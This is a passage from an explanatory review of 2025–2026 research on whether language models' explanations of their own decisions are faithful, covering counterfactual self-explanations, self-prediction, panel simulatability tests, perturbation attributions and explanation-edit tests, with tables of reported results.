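
| Task | Average validity, any change | Average validity, smallest change | o3's excess distance, any change | o3's excess distance, smallest change |
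|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| house prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When o3 could choose any change that would flip its decision, its counterfactuals were valid every time, but on the heart disease task they overshot the decision boundary by half the span of the data. Readers learn little about the model from such answers, because anyone who knows that big houses cost more could guess that the largest possible house would be classed as expensive.

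When prompted for the smallest change, the models mostly gave counterfactuals that did not cross the decision boundary. They gave the exact nearest counterfactual for 14.9% of inputs on average, compared with 2.9% under the other prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The last column makes the models look better than they were, because excess distance is measured only for valid counterfactuals. The models tended to make a small change however far the input was from the boundary, which works only when the input is near it. An excess distance of 0.02 therefore doesn't show that o3 could locate its boundary.

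Mayne and colleagues got similar results with 20 rewordings of each prompt, with more randomness in the models' output and with three other measures of distance. (They label the distance check as using house prices, but its baseline figures are identical to Llama's on the income task, so the label is probably wrong.)

An answer that overshoots can still be a good starting point for a search. If the model refuses our applicant at £30,000 and approves her at £90,000, the bank can try £60,000 and keep halving the gap between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one. Six runs narrow it to less than £1,000. The bank then has a tested counterfactual, without relying on the model to predict its own decisions.

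### Why the models miss

One possible cause of invalid counterfactuals is that a language model has no stable decision boundary. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma from the input can unexpectedly change the output. Mayne and colleagues tested this explanation by asking Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 wordings. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

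Trouble calculating distances may also have held back the models without extended reasoning. When given a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, they were right in 58% to 72% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. On the same test, the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and 100%, and o3 scored 100%, but all three still failed to find the nearest counterfactual for most inputs.

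That leaves self-prediction, a model's ability to predict its own answer in another conversation. The team read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering. In them, the model compared distances competently but never mentioned how it would itself classify the changed house. It reasoned about house prices in general, and often wrote as if another model would make the decision.

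The team then gave this model a six-step plan. It had to propose a changed house, predict its own answer, move the proposal closer or further away accordingly, and repeat for at least five houses before choosing one. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, about 30 more houses out of 1,600, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The model often predicted its own answers wrongly. In one trace, it concluded that taking 500 square feet off a 10,000-square-foot house would probably bring the price below $1.5 million, reasoning only that area matters a lot.

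The team tested the plan on only one model and one task, so the result doesn't show that language models can't do self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models lack the skill because nothing in their usual training rewards it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes such a reward. During training, the developers change a factor in the prompt and record whether the model's decision flips. The model gets the reward if its explanation mentions the factors that flip the decision and leaves out those that don't.

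### Counterfactuals for written text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model edited the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, then classified the edited version.

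Larger models did much better. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer 4% of the time and the largest model's 89%, averaged over three prompts. Across both tasks, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while Kalyvas and colleagues tested models as small as one billion.

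With a plain prompt that asked for minimal changes, the largest Llama model produced valid counterfactuals for 82% of reviews and 87% of sentence pairs. When a closely related Llama model of the same size was asked for the smallest change on the tabular tasks, only 10% to 25% of its counterfactuals were valid. The likely reason is that a model can learn the opposite of "dull" from ordinary language, but not how many square feet it will treat as expensive. A valid edit to a review may therefore show only that the model has learned which words are favourable.

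It is also unclear how many of these edits changed more than they needed to. Nobody can classify every possible review, so Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, which doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. In their example, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, and the counterfactual reverses all three criticisms, though reversing two might have been enough.

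One of the three prompts told the model to list the words behind its decision and change only those. The edits were closer to the original and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues say this prompt made the explanations less faithful, but they report average validity of 63% with it, 62% with the plain prompt and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer. This prompt was worse than the plain one on both tasks only for the three largest Qwen models.

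### Explanations that help others predict a model

An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary exactly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own decisions help an observer predict what the models would decide on changed inputs (counterfactual simulatability). Two of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study.

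One study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each model answered and explained its answer in its own words. A panel of five language models then predicted the model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

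For six of the datasets, the similar case was another entry from the same data that differed in at most two features. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas and needed a different rule. The team used existing entries because inserting random words or letting a language model invent changes can produce nonsensical cases. They allowed two features to differ because changing only one can't test whether an explanation captures interactions. They didn't allow more because, if the new case is too different, a correct prediction may depend on how the model handles factors the explanation never mentioned.

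The team calculated the share of the panel's errors that the explanations removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the largest Qwen 3 model, the panel's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. This is 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, a normalised gain of about 36%. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

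Some of this gain came from correcting a bias in the panel. When a model's answer stayed the same, its members wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. The two strongest members gained only about 5 points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a capable reader may learn less from the explanations than the averages suggest.

The team replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, to test whether it mattered that the explanation was the model's own.

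| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically significant but small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

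The averages also hide bad failures. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five panel members were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although their definition doesn't require the panel to have been right without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

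Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful overall, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for a diabetes dataset. They made the panel's predictions worse for every Gemma 3 model.

### Whether the two results conflict

The same model could do well on the 2026 study's task and badly on the 2025 study's. Suppose the bank's model explains that it refused our applicant because her income was too low for the loan. A reader could correctly predict that it would approve her on £90,000 and still refuse her on £25,000, but wouldn't know whether £44,000 was enough. The explanation would help a panel predict the model's decisions in many similar cases, even if the model couldn't identify the income at which its decision would change.

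The 2026 study also required less precision. It sorted numerical features into broad bands, such as three to five years with an employer, whereas the 2025 study required the right age to the year or the right area to within 500 square feet. A rough explanation gets some credit if it improves the panel's guesses, but a counterfactual that stops one step short of the boundary is invalid. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish small misses from large ones.

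The two papers come closest to disagreeing about self-knowledge. One says that models lack knowledge of their own decision boundaries, and the other that they have privileged access to their own reasoning. But a model's own explanation had an advantage of only two to four points over another model's, and a model would need far more self-knowledge than that suggests to name its nearest counterfactual. Explanations also helped less as the new case moved further from the original, at least for the one model on which the team tested this.

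The two studies tested no models in common, so newer models might also be better at finding their decision boundaries. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2025 experiment on a model released in 2026, though a recent one could have been missed. The closest is the text experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, but it used older models and couldn't identify the nearest counterfactual. The newest models in the 2026 study of explanations, such as GPT-5.2, date from 2025.

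### Asking a model compared with perturbing its input

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares explanations that models write with explanations obtained by changing the input. Three small models answered questions about short passages. A separate program, MExGen, changed each passage to find the parts that most influenced the answer, and a template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted how the model would answer a different question about the same passage.

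| Explanation given to GPT-5 mini | How it was obtained | Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| most influential sentence | perturbing the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| most influential word | perturbing the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| explanation written after the answer | asking the model | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| step-by-step reasoning before the answer | asking the model | 18.4 to 24.0 |

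For all three models, pointing to the most influential sentence helped 7 to 14 points more than the model's after-the-fact explanation. Pointing to a single word gave too little context to be useful. Having another language model rewrite the attributions in more fluent prose added only about 2 points, which fits the earlier finding that well-written text about SHAP values helped little.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. Reasoning written by the Llama model raised the accuracy of predictions about that model by 24.0 points, but it also raised accuracy for the other two models by 18.2 points on average. In one case the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to give a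 founding date for the Eastern one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations for users were more helpful than their reasoning traces. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. The tasks also differed, since one team changed features of a case and the other kept the passage but changed the question. Hong and Roth used only one dataset and models with seven or eight billion parameters, so their ranking may not apply to larger models or to loan decisions.

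### Editing the explanation instead of the input

Another test changes the explanation but not the case. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from earlier work. If a model says it refused an applicant because their income is too low, the tester edits the explanation slightly so that it supports approval. The model then answers the original question in a new session, given the edited explanation. If it switches to approval, the original explanation counts as faithful.

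The test shows that the explanation can influence the decision, but not that it influenced the original one. A model that follows whatever text it is given would pass with almost any explanation, even one unrelated to its original answer. The explanations in the main experiments were also not always the model's own reasons. They came from questions the model first answered incorrectly, and the team had it write new explanations supporting the correct answers.

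Dhaini and colleagues compared the edit test with a score that averages three other checks, and the two disagreed about roughly half of the explanations. Part of this disagreement may come from the team's cut-off, which counted only the top quarter of the averaged scores as faithful. If the edit test passed three-quarters of the explanations, for example, the two measures would disagree about at least half, even if they ranked every explanation in the same order.

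The study mainly aimed to find which explanations make good worked examples in a prompt. Across five of its six tasks, examples chosen for high scores on the edit test raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points over randomly chosen ones, while examples chosen for low scores raised it by 2.8 points. On the sixth task, school mathematics, the low-scoring examples cut accuracy by 38 points.
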